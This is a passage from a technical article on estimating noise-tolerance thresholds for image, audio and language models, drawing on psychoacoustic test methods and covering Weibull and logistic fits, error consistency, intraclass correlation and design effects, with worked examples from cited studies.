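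AlexNet got 30% of the photographs wrong before the researchers added any noise. The midpoint of its curve, halfway between the 6.25% guess rate and 70%, is therefore about 38% correct. The midpoint for VGG-16 is 48%. The 50% point therefore falls at a different place on each curve, as it does for implant users who miss some words even without noise.

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (*PsyPhy*, 2016) removed this difference by choosing pictures separately for each of five networks. For each of 1,000 categories, they took the training picture that the network classified correctly with the most confidence, which they call the preferred view. They blurred it, covered part of it, added black and white specks or changed it in other ways. Each kind of change had 200 fixed levels, spaced more closely near the original picture.

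RichardWebster and colleagues plotted accuracy against the level of distortion as an item-response curve. Each point comes from one trial per category. They smoothed the curve over 15 neighbouring levels instead of fitting a psychometric function, and summarized it by the area underneath. They didn't report a 50% threshold.

The area under the curve requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but it depends on the strongest blur tested, and blur has no natural maximum. Extending the test to much stronger blur lowers the same network's average accuracy but does not change the blur level at which it gets half of the pictures right.

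Each network also has its own set of preferred views, which make it look more tolerant than it would be with ordinary pictures. The 24 human participants had only five trials for each kind of distortion, all at one level, so their scores can't be used to plot a curve or estimate a threshold.

### Contrast thresholds for multimodal models

Multimodal language models accept pictures and answer in words, so researchers can give them something like an eye test. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports 50% thresholds from such a test of eight open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

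Their test used noise as the signal to be detected. Each picture contained random noise, filtered so that its light and dark patches were all roughly the same size. The researchers give this size as a spatial frequency, in cycles per degree of the visual field, with higher frequencies for finer patterns. At each frequency they used 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 (a uniform grey picture) to 0.8. They asked whether the picture contained a pattern and measured the share of "yes" answers, using ten different noise pictures for each combination of frequency, contrast and question wording.

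To these shares they fitted a Weibull function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the model outputs "yes" half the time, which equals α(ln 2)^(1/β). If β is 2, for example, the threshold is about 0.83α.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked the question in 25 ways. Ten versions replaced the word "pattern" with another noun, such as "structure" or "motif", ten added an adjective such as "visible", and five changed the word order. With 160 contrasts, ten pictures and 25 wordings, each model gave 40,000 answers at every spatial frequency. Adaptive runs of 30 trials per wording would have needed 750 answers. Using fewer trials could matter even when testing machines, because the researchers give the amount of computing required as a reason for not testing more models.

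No model matched human contrast sensitivity in both shape and scale. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86 across frequencies, but its absolute error was tied for the largest of the eight models.

The wording changed the answers, and therefore the estimated thresholds. The InternVL2.5 models were the most sensitive to it, and LLaVA-1.5 was among the most stable. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a careful observer could look at a picture of filtered noise and say that it contains noise but no motif. A model that always says "yes" is perfectly stable, so stability doesn't prove that a measurement is good. For each model's main result, the researchers averaged over all 25 wordings, which gives one curve but hides how much the results varied between wordings.

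### A yes/no threshold includes willingness to say "yes"

A threshold from yes/no answers depends on both how well the observer can tell a pattern from a blank picture and how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes". Suppose a model's evidence for a pattern is a number that varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 for blank pictures and rises by 1 for every 0.02 of contrast.

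| | Says "yes" when the evidence exceeds | "Yes" to blank pictures | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing model | 1 | 16% | contrast of 0.02 |
| Cautious model | 2 | 2% | contrast of 0.04 |

The second model's threshold is twice the first's, even though both receive the same evidence. A change in wording can also shift a model's threshold if it makes the model more or less likely to output "yes".

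The Weibull formula adds to the problem because it assumes that the observer never answers "yes" at zero contrast. If a model answers "yes" to at least half of the blank pictures, its curve starts at 50% or higher, so it has no 50% threshold. The lowest of the 160 contrasts is zero, so the study's data can show how often each model answers "yes" to a blank picture. The speech tests described earlier avoid the problem because the listener must repeat the words. An image test can reduce it by showing two pictures and asking which one contains the pattern.

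Cai and colleagues compared 45 image encoders with human vision without asking the models any questions. An encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers. The researchers gave each encoder a patterned picture and a plain one, and measured the angle between the two lists. They checked whether this angle was similar at all the contrasts that people can only just see, and whether it grew as the contrast rose. The method removes wording and response bias, but it produces no right or wrong answers, so it has no 50% point. Some encoders produced practically no difference between the two pictures near the human threshold.

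A model that can detect faint patterns at a given spatial frequency, and so has a low contrast threshold there, may be easily disturbed by noise at that frequency. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also added filtered noise to ordinary photographs and asked two InternVL3 models to classify them. The noise had the same power at every spatial frequency, but it disrupted classification most at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting patterns.

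### Audio-language models at five noise levels

An audio-language model answers questions about a recording, for example which animal is making a sound or what emotion a speaker expresses. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, on recordings with white noise added at SNRs of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 dB. Both models maintained their performance down to 0 dB, but it dropped severely at lower SNRs.

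The paper reports a curve but no threshold, and the tested levels are too far apart to locate one precisely. For a listener with a slope of 0.15 per dB, the score rises from 5% to 95% within about 10 dB, which is the gap between adjacent levels in this test. If the models' curves are that steep, the results show only that their scores start to fall between 0 and −10 dB.

The lower end of the curve is also uncertain. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so a model that hears nothing can get some right by guessing, and may do better than chance if the question gives hints. Mousavi and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning, and had another language model rate how closely each explanation matched the one for the clean recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On one set of questions, Audio Flamingo 3 still scored 3.57 at −20 dB, where the recording is almost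 pure noise, and 3.65 when the researchers replaced the recording with silence. Qwen2.5-Omni more often responded that it could hear nothing.

A tester who wants a threshold for such a model therefore needs its score in silence, which is the real guess rate and may differ from one divided by the number of options.

### What is a noise level in text?

Text has no loudness, so researchers usually state the amount of noise as a rate. A character rate of 10% means each character has a 10% chance of changing, while a word rate of 10% means each word has a 10% chance of being deleted. The two rates are not equivalent, because at a character rate of 10%, a five-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one changed letter.

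Language models add a further complication because a program called a tokenizer first cuts their input into tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words. Removing a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but changing one letter can make the tokenizer cut the word into several unfamiliar pieces.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effects of noise at 13 fixed rates from 0 to 50%. Their main results come from nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so a computer can compare meanings. The score is the correlation between the models' and people's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences, divided by the same correlation for clean text.

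| | Words removed | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Token changes per original token, at a 10% rate | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Share of the clean score kept, at a 10% rate | 87% to 89% | 51% to 63% |
| Fitted decay rate k | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Fitted exponent β | 1.181 | 0.958 |

The decay rates come from an exponential curve, in which the share of the clean score that remains at rate ε is exp(−kε). With k = 1.5, the score halves when 46% of the words are missing. The fitted curve is less reliable for characters. With the highest k, it predicts that the score halves at a rate of 8%, but every model still kept at least 51% of its clean score at 10%, which implies that the score halves at a rate slightly above 10%.

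Tao and colleagues do not report a threshold, and a halved correlation is not the same as half of the answers right. Their results suggest that a threshold for missing words would hardly distinguish the nine models, which all kept between 63% and 65% of their clean scores with 30% of the words removed. The models differ more under character noise, partly because they use different tokenizers. The spread was roughly half as large among models with the same tokenizer.

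### A curve that is steepest at the start

The exponents in the last row of the table come from a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential:

f(ε) = (1 − c) exp(−(kε)^β) + c

Here c is the share of the score that remains however much noise is added. If c is zero, the curve is the Weibull function from the contrast test, flipped vertically.

An exponent of 1 means that each further change destroys the same proportion of what is left. The exponent for characters is close to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.899 to 1.017. The exponent for words is higher, and its interval, from 1.028 to 1.334, only just excludes 1. An exponent above 1 makes the curve fall slowly at first and faster later. Tao and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that the first few missing words do disproportionate damage.

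These shapes weaken one reason for choosing 50%, which is that speech-in-noise curves are steepest near the midpoint. With an exponent of 1, the curve is steepest where there is no noise. With the word exponent and c = 0, it is steepest at about 86% of the clean score. Plotting the same curve against the logarithm of the noise rate, as the decibel scale does for sound, makes it S-shaped and moves the steepest point to 37% of the clean score.

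Tao and colleagues also tested 18 text-generating language models. They compared the models' next-token predictions before and after adding noise, but did not assess whether answers were correct. At a character rate of 10%, the predictions of larger Qwen2.5-Instruct models generally changed more than those of smaller ones. The divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.306 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.362 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

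### Extra characters in mathematics questions

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage cheating in online exams by inserting invisible characters after every visible character in a question. People see nothing unusual, but a model given the copied text receives all the extra characters. When the researchers scored the models' answers, larger models within each family tolerated the extra characters better. A larger model's predictions may therefore shift more while its final answers suffer less.

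This table shows the share of school mathematics problems that Qwen3-30B solved:

| Characters inserted after each character | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step thinking mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Without thinking mode | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Without thinking mode, with one worked example of removing the noise | not given | 78.8% | 20.8% | 8.5% |

Zhuo and colleagues report only these scores, but linear interpolation between them gives rough thresholds. In thinking mode, the model's score falls to 50% at about 1.15 inserted characters. Without thinking mode, the threshold is about 0.9, and a single worked example raises it to about 1.5. Instructions can therefore change a text threshold, as they changed the contrast thresholds. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems with three inserted characters, so its threshold is beyond the tested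 range.

The number of inserted characters is an incomplete measure of the noise, because their variety also affects accuracy. Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 67.1% when all the inserted characters were the same, but 2.2% when the researchers drew them from a set of 256. Text length also matters. Putting a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem hardly changed accuracy without thinking mode on clean text, but with one inserted character it lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%.

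Accuracy didn't always fall as the noise increased. When the researchers inserted a visible letter "A" after each character, the model solved only 3.2% of the problems, but it solved more when they inserted two. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, and the anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced it to treat every character as a separate token. A curve that falls and then rises violates the one assumption Levitt considers essential for a simple staircase, so an adaptive test could settle at the wrong level or fail to settle.

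Splitting words into letters barely reduces a large model's accuracy if the text is otherwise clean. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, although the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. A threshold in inserted characters can't be converted into a rate of replaced ones, because inserting characters leaves the original text intact while replacing them destroys some of it.

### The midpoint between clean accuracy and guessing

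Some engineers define a threshold that allows for guessing. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, were interested in analog computer chips, which use less energy than digital ones but make small random errors. They simulated these errors by adding noise to the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They then fitted this curve to the accuracy at different noise levels σ:

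accuracy = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + exp((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_max is the best accuracy, a_min is normally the accuracy of random guessing, and s determines how gradually the curve falls. The threshold μ is the noise level at which accuracy is halfway between a_max and a_min. For a network with ten possible answers and a best accuracy of 60%, the halfway accuracy is 35%. This threshold corresponds to T in the psychometric function, not to the 50%-correct point.

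The same rule works for text. Tao and colleagues tested a small Qwen2.5 model on two classification tasks with character noise. On film reviews, which are either positive or negative, the model scored 90% on clean text, so the midpoint between random guessing and its clean score is 70%. Its accuracy fell to that level at a character noise rate of about 21%. On news articles with four possible topics, it scored 67% on clean text and fell to the midpoint of 46% at a noise rate of 30%. A plain 50% threshold would be useless for the film reviews, because random guessing already gives that score.

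*Walking Noise* usually trained a new network at each noise level. Midpoints measured this way show how well a network design can learn to cope with noise, not how much noise one finished network tolerates. The networks also learned to produce larger numbers, which made the added noise relatively weaker, so the noise level σ is not an SNR.

When Borras and colleagues multiplied the numbers in a single layer by random factors, some networks had no midpoint because they lost no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, even at σ = 10¹⁰. These networks had learned to use two widely separated groups of values, which still carried the information after the multiplication. The researchers compared their lowest accuracy instead.

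### Several thresholds on one curve

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measured how the error of five small networks grows with noise. They added noise to the numerical inputs at fixed levels from σ = 0 to σ = 1, in steps of 0.01. At each level, they estimated an upper limit that the error stays below with 95% probability and divided it by the error on clean inputs.

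They fitted these values with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that is steepest before its halfway point:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The curve rises from d to a. The parameter b sets how fast it rises, and c is the point where it is steepest, which is only 37% of the way up. Levene and Harris mark c and several other points that could serve as a threshold, including the knee, where the curve bends most sharply upwards, and the level at which the error limit reaches twice the clean error.

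They scaled the noise to the natural variation of each input, so σ = 1 means that noise and signal have equal power. The SNR is then −20 log₁₀ σ. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with noise on every pixel, the three points are:

| Point on the curve | Noise level σ | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit twice the clean error | 0.15 | 16.3 dB |
| Knee | 0.19 | 14.6 dB |
| Steepest point | 0.40 | 8.0 dB |

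The same network's threshold thus varies by more than 8 dB with the definition. None of the three points corresponds to 50% correct.

The definition of the threshold can even reverse a ranking of networks. Levene and Harris rescaled each fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and checked which stayed lowest. By this measure, the most robust of the five networks was one that predicts cancer death rates from the calendar year. Yet its error limit reached twice the clean error at σ = 0.055, a lower σ than for any other network. Its fitted curve climbs towards 242 times the clean error, so a doubling barely shows after rescaling. A network for diagnosing heart disease came fourth, although its error limit had not reached twice the clean error even at σ = 1.

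## In what ways do a model's errors depend on one another?

A tester who fits a psychometric function usually assumes that trials are independent given the level. Two trials at level x then both succeed with probability p(x)², where p(x) is the chance of success at that level.

But items differ in difficulty. Each item i has its own curve pᵢ(x), and p(x) is the average over all items. Trials may still be independent given the level and the item, in which case two trials with item i both succeed with probability pᵢ(x)². Averaging over the items gives

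P(both right) = p(x)² + V(x)

where V(x) is the variance of pᵢ(x) across items. If items differ at all, V(x) is above zero, and two trials with the same item agree more often than the level alone would predict. The intraclass correlation measures how much more:

intraclass correlation = V(x) / (p(x)(1 − p(x)))

Suppose at some noise level a model has a 90% chance of success on half the items and a 10% chance on the other half. Its score is 50%. Two trials with the same item both succeed 41% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if trials were independent, and the intraclass correlation is 0.64.

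### Repeating the same trial

The test item, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and the noise sample together determine a model's input. If the model is deterministic, 100 runs with all three unchanged give the same answer and no more information than one run. With fresh noise, the model can get a sentence right once and wrong the next time at the same SNR, because the loudest moments of the noise cover different syllables.

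Language models can add their own randomness. They calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores into variance between questions and variance within questions, which comes from different answers to the same question. Wang measured both for the differences in score between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a set of questions about computer code. The variance within questions was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and the variance between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A higher temperature therefore makes repeated answers to a question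 less alike, but repeating a question still provides no information about other questions.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5, which doesn't let the user set the temperature, on the same 43 software requirements. About 96% of its test cases were valid each time, and for 33 requirements the number of valid cases was the same in all three runs. With so few failures, even independent runs would often agree, so this is weak evidence about how repeated runs behave near a 50% threshold.

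Even at temperature zero, repeats can differ because of rounding, but different texts are not necessarily independent evidence. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result slightly, and that order depends on how many requests a server processes together. In an experiment for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen3 model responded 1,000 times at temperature zero to a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. Both are correct, so a tester who had asked only for the birthplace would have marked every answer right.

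Software that keeps the order of additions fixed made all 1,000 texts identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

Rounding matters more when a model reasons at length before it answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation was zero.

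*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rounding effects noticeably change token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but have much less effect on those near 0 or 1. Repeats may therefore vary more if noise leaves a model undecided between two answers. A score of 50% doesn't show that the model is undecided, since it could be almost certain of the right answer on half the items and of a wrong one on the rest.

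### Trials that share an item

Some items can be identified in much more noise than others. *Speech Perception in Older Hearing Impaired Listeners* cites experiments in which the SNR needed to identify a consonant varied by more than 40 dB across consonants. An earlier version of the paper's training programme changed the SNR after every answer. Those changes would have depended mostly on which consonant came up, and only slightly on what the listener had learned.

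Test developers can make items more alike in difficulty by adjusting their sound levels, as Nilsson and colleagues did for the Hearing in Noise Test. *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test* reports that the thresholds of individual words had a standard deviation of 3.0 dB before adjustment. The developers expected adjustments of up to 3 dB to reduce this to 1.2 dB.

Suppose half of the words are one standard deviation easier than average, half are one standard deviation harder, and each word's curve has a slope of 0.15 per dB. Before the adjustment, a listener gets 86% of the easier words and 14% of the harder ones right at the average threshold, and the intraclass correlation is 0.51. After the adjustment, the scores are 67% and 33%, and the correlation is 0.12.

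Sentences adjusted to be equally difficult for human listeners may differ widely in difficulty for a recogniser. In the test of single speech sounds described earlier, no single recogniser was good at predicting which items people would find hard.

Questions for language models also vary widely in difficulty. Wang found that models' success rates on individual questions closely follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall accuracy. The variance is p(1 − p)/2, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5. For a model with 50% accuracy, about 41% of the questions would have a success rate below 10% or above 90%. These results come from ordinary benchmarks with no added noise. Noise could increase or decrease the variation in difficulty, so a tester has to measure the correlation at the noise levels of interest.

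The correlation can reach 1 even when each trial uses fresh noise. If an image model labels every noisy picture "bottle", as some early networks nearly did, it gets every bottle right and everything else wrong.

### Words in the same sentence

Many speech tests count several words per sentence, and these words tend to be right or wrong together. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988), in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition*, found a simple way to measure this tendency. If a listener recognises each of n words independently with probability p, the whole sentence is right with probability pⁿ. Boothroyd and Nittrouer replace n with a number j that they calculate from the two scores:

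P(whole) = P(part)ʲ, so j = ln P(whole) / ln P(part)

The j-factor is the effective number of independent parts in a whole. For a whole with n parts, it equals n if the parts are recognised independently, and 1 if recognising any part guarantees recognising the rest.

Forty students with normal hearing listened to four-word sentences in noise. Some were meaningful, such as "most birds can fly", and others were random strings of words, such as "girls white car blink". This table compares two conditions with similar word scores. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages.

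| Material | SNR | Words right | Whole strings right | Expected if words were independent | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful sentences | −6 dB | 70.2% | 46.3% | 24.3% | 2.2 |
| Random words | 0 dB | 68.6% | 22.8% | 22.1% | 3.9 |

In the meaningful sentences, j is ln 0.463 / ln 0.702, or about 2.2, so the four words behave like roughly two independent ones. The random words are close to independent. Averaging j over individual listeners gave similar values, 2.21 for the meaningful sentences and 4.13 for the random words. The average was 3.33 for sentences with correct grammar but little meaning, such as "ducks eat old tape".

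For meaningful sentences, j also fell as the noise increased. On Boothroyd and Nittrouer's fitted line, j is about 2.4 when listeners get 90% of the words right and 2.05 when they get half right. The words therefore depend more on one another near the threshold than in easy conditions. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that sentence scores near the threshold cluster at 0% and 100%.

The j-factor uses only the share of sentences that listeners get completely right. The precision of a word score also depends on how often they get one, two or three words right, so the j-factor is not the same as the effective number of trials.

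In models that write text one token at a time, one error can also lead to others because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Looping in speech recognisers is an extreme case. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a small rounding difference changed the rest of an answer. In one run, the most likely next word was "know", at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In another run of the same question, rounding had put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points, and the two answers diverged from there.

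An engineer can calculate j for a recogniser from the same two scores. Random words are especially useful because people recognise each one almost independently of the others. A value well below four would suggest that the recogniser's way of writing text makes its errors on different words depend on one another, although differences in difficulty between recordings could also lower j.

### Trials in the same session or conversation

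A model with fixed weights starts every separate call from the same state. It can't tire or improve with practice, as long as the tester turns off any memory feature and the provider doesn't replace the model during the test. Calls that a server handles at the same time can affect each other's rounding, but no information passes between them.

Within one conversation, the input for each question includes the earlier questions and answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained very unreliable in long exchanges even at temperature zero, and attributed this to small numerical differences that build up over tokens and turns. Earlier trials could also help, since a single worked example greatly improved Qwen3-30B's score on mathematics problems with inserted characters. If a tester ran a whole noise test in one conversation and revealed the correct answers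 along the way, each trial could serve as a worked example for the next.

Wang points out that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, so researchers can't get truly independent repeat trials from them. Practice effects can be large. According to *Validation of the Adaptive Danish Sentence Test (DAST)*, average thresholds on Dantale II, a Danish matrix test, fell by 3.2 dB between the first and sixth measurements. With a slope of 0.15 per dB, a listener who got half the words right in the first measurement would get about 87% right at the same SNR in the sixth. On the DAST, which has more varied sentences, thresholds improved by 0.7 dB after six measurements and 1.0 dB after 22.

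This kind of learning makes trials close together more alike than trials far apart. People also get tired, and their answers can depend on the trials just before. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) describes these effects as typically small and usually a problem only when scores are near chance. It recommends showing the items in a different random order to each participant, so that people don't appear to find the same items hard merely because those items came last.

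### Models that fail on the same items

Two models can also fail on the same items, so testing a second model may provide less new information than it seems to. *Beyond accuracy* introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance.

Here is an invented result for two models that classify the same 100 pictures:

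| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Model A wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The models agree on 48 + 28 = 76 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the expected agreement is 52%. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

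κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the models are equally accurate, a κ of 0.5 is equivalent to model B copying model A's outcome on half of the pictures and being independent of it on the other half.

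Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 image networks with people on altered pictures. One set combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was similar, at 0.066, between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. Between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, κ was 0.711. In all three experiments with altered pictures, the networks agreed with each other more than people did.

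Wang found that language models with similar overall accuracy also do similarly on individual questions, and suggested that this is because their training data and methods are similar.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, so a low κ doesn't always mean that two systems find different items hard. If one model gets 60% right and another 90%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model fails on every item the better one fails on. This limit matters in noise tests because two systems with different noise thresholds usually have different accuracies at any shared noise level.

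The estimates are also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. They also reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image models with human observers by repeatedly resampling its trials. People still agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people. But each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be due to chance. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system, with an accuracy of about 75% and no higher than 90%.

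Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to judge differences between models, however. All of the models classified the same pictures, so an unusual set of pictures would shift many of their results in the same direction. Testing the difference between two models directly could therefore separate some pairs whose intervals overlap.

### What a tester can remove by design

Dependence on trial order is the easiest kind to remove when testing a model, because the tester can make a separate call for every trial. In tests of people, practice lists and random order only reduce it. Exact repeats are harmless as long as the tester doesn't count them as new trials. A tester can repeat a question to measure the model's own randomness, but should treat the answers as one group.

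If the supply of items is large enough, a tester can use a new one for each trial. The items still differ in difficulty, but no two trials share one. When items are scarce and have to be repeated, using new noise each time makes the repeats less alike, but their errors still depend on one another because some items are harder for that model.

The links between words in a sentence come from the language and from how the listener or model uses it. Scoring each sentence as a single outcome avoids counting linked words separately, but it discards information about individual words. Using random words would weaken the links for people, but the test would be less like ordinary speech.

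Weaknesses that models share come from the models themselves. Giving each model different items would make the sampling of items independent, but a difference in scores could then come from the items. When comparing models, it is usually better to give them the same items and account for the dependence in the analysis. Even small differences need this care because *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that conclusions about language models can change when researchers draw another set of answers to the same inputs.

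## What does that dependence do to the threshold and its error bar?

Dependence between trials can make the error bar around a threshold too narrow, and it can move the threshold itself. The first problem is more common because it happens whenever a tester counts related trials as separate evidence, whether the levels are fixed or adaptive. The threshold shifts mainly with staircases that treat right and wrong answers differently. The examples below that use invented tests are calculations, not published findings.

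### From an error in the score to an error in decibels

Suppose a recogniser transcribes 100 words at an SNR where it gets half of them right. If the words are independent, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Dividing this by a slope of 0.15 per dB gives a standard error of 0.33 dB for the threshold.

That slope is realistic for a sentence test. *The Effect of Age, Type of Noise, and Cochlear Implants* reports 16% per dB for its own test and cites values from about 10% to 18% for others. At 10% per dB, the same 100 words would give a standard error of 0.5 dB.

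Now suppose the trials come in groups of m, such as the words of one sentence or several noisy versions of one picture. Each outcome has variance v = p(1 − p), and any two outcomes in a group have a correlation of r, the intraclass correlation. The sum of m outcomes then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by m² gives

variance of the group's average = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

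Independent trials would give v/m. The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective number of trials = number of trials / design effect

If the 100 words come from 20 five-word sentences with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The words then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.33 to 0.33 × √3 = 0.58 dB.

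The dependence can be even stronger in real sentence scores. Hu and colleagues list the scores of one implant user who took two 20-sentence tests under the same conditions. They counted morphemes, which are units of meaning such as "hit" and "s" in "hits". The listener heard 15 of the 40 sentences at 5 dB and got six of them completely right and three completely wrong. The intraclass correlation from those 15 scores is about 0.59, so the 97 morphemes in those sentences carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

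The two tests, each with about 125 morphemes, gave speech reception thresholds (SRTs) of 2.1 and 4.6 dB. I assume the slope of 0.064 per dB that Dingemanse and Goedegebure measured for implant users. If the morphemes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 dB, and the 2.5 dB gap would suggest that something had changed between the tests. With r = 0.59, the standard error is about 2 dB, and the gap is unremarkable.

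### Why more noise samples soon stop helping

An engineer can easily run the same items again with fresh noise, but the gain is limited. This table assumes r = 0.6 for trials that share an item, a score of 50% and a slope of 0.15 per dB:

| Test | Trials | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 noise sample each | 200 | 200 | 0.24 dB |
| 200 items, 10 noise samples each | 2,000 | 312 | 0.19 dB |
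| 200 items, 100 noise samples each | 20,000 | 331 | 0.18 dB |
| 2,000 items, 1 noise sample each | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.07 dB |

With ten noise samples per item, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. An engineer who treats the 2,000 trials as independent would report an error of 0.07 dB instead of 0.19 dB. Even with more noise samples, each item can count as at most 1/r independent trials, which is 1.67 here, so 200 items can count as at most 333.

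Correlations this high are unusual in the fields where the design effect is a standard tool. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which covers experiments on whole groups of students, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for language models that answered the same programming questions repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each answer ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to the model's size.

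Different questions can be almost as redundant if they share a source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40, so the whole test provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions.

A tiny correlation can also matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined score differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but each subject has about 859 questions, so the design effect is 1 + 858 × 0.001, or about 1.9. This reduces the effective number of questions by almost half.

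None of these correlations comes from a noise-threshold test. A tester could estimate r in a pilot study and use it to plan the main test, but the estimate may be poor. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical and social trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate r precisely enough to plan the main trial.

### When dependence moves a staircase's target

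In a staircase, each answer determines the next level, so the trials depend on one another. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* explains that testers can still fit a curve to the answers, because the fit only requires trials to be independent given the level. Repeating an item breaks this assumption, because the earlier answer to it also indicates how hard the item is.

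Consider a two-down, one-up staircase, which settles at 70.7% correct when trials are independent. Suppose the tester uses one item, with fresh noise, until the level changes, and then draws a new item. Two right answers in a row, which lower the level, now have a probability of p² + r·p(1 − p), so the staircase settles where

p² + r·p(1 − p) = 0.5

The table gives the solutions, and the corresponding levels for a slope of 0.15 per dB with no guesses or lapses:

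| Correlation r | Score where the staircase settles | Distance from the SRT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7% | +1.5 dB |
| 0.3 | 65.8% | +1.1 dB |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | +0.7 dB |
| 1 | 50% | 0 dB |

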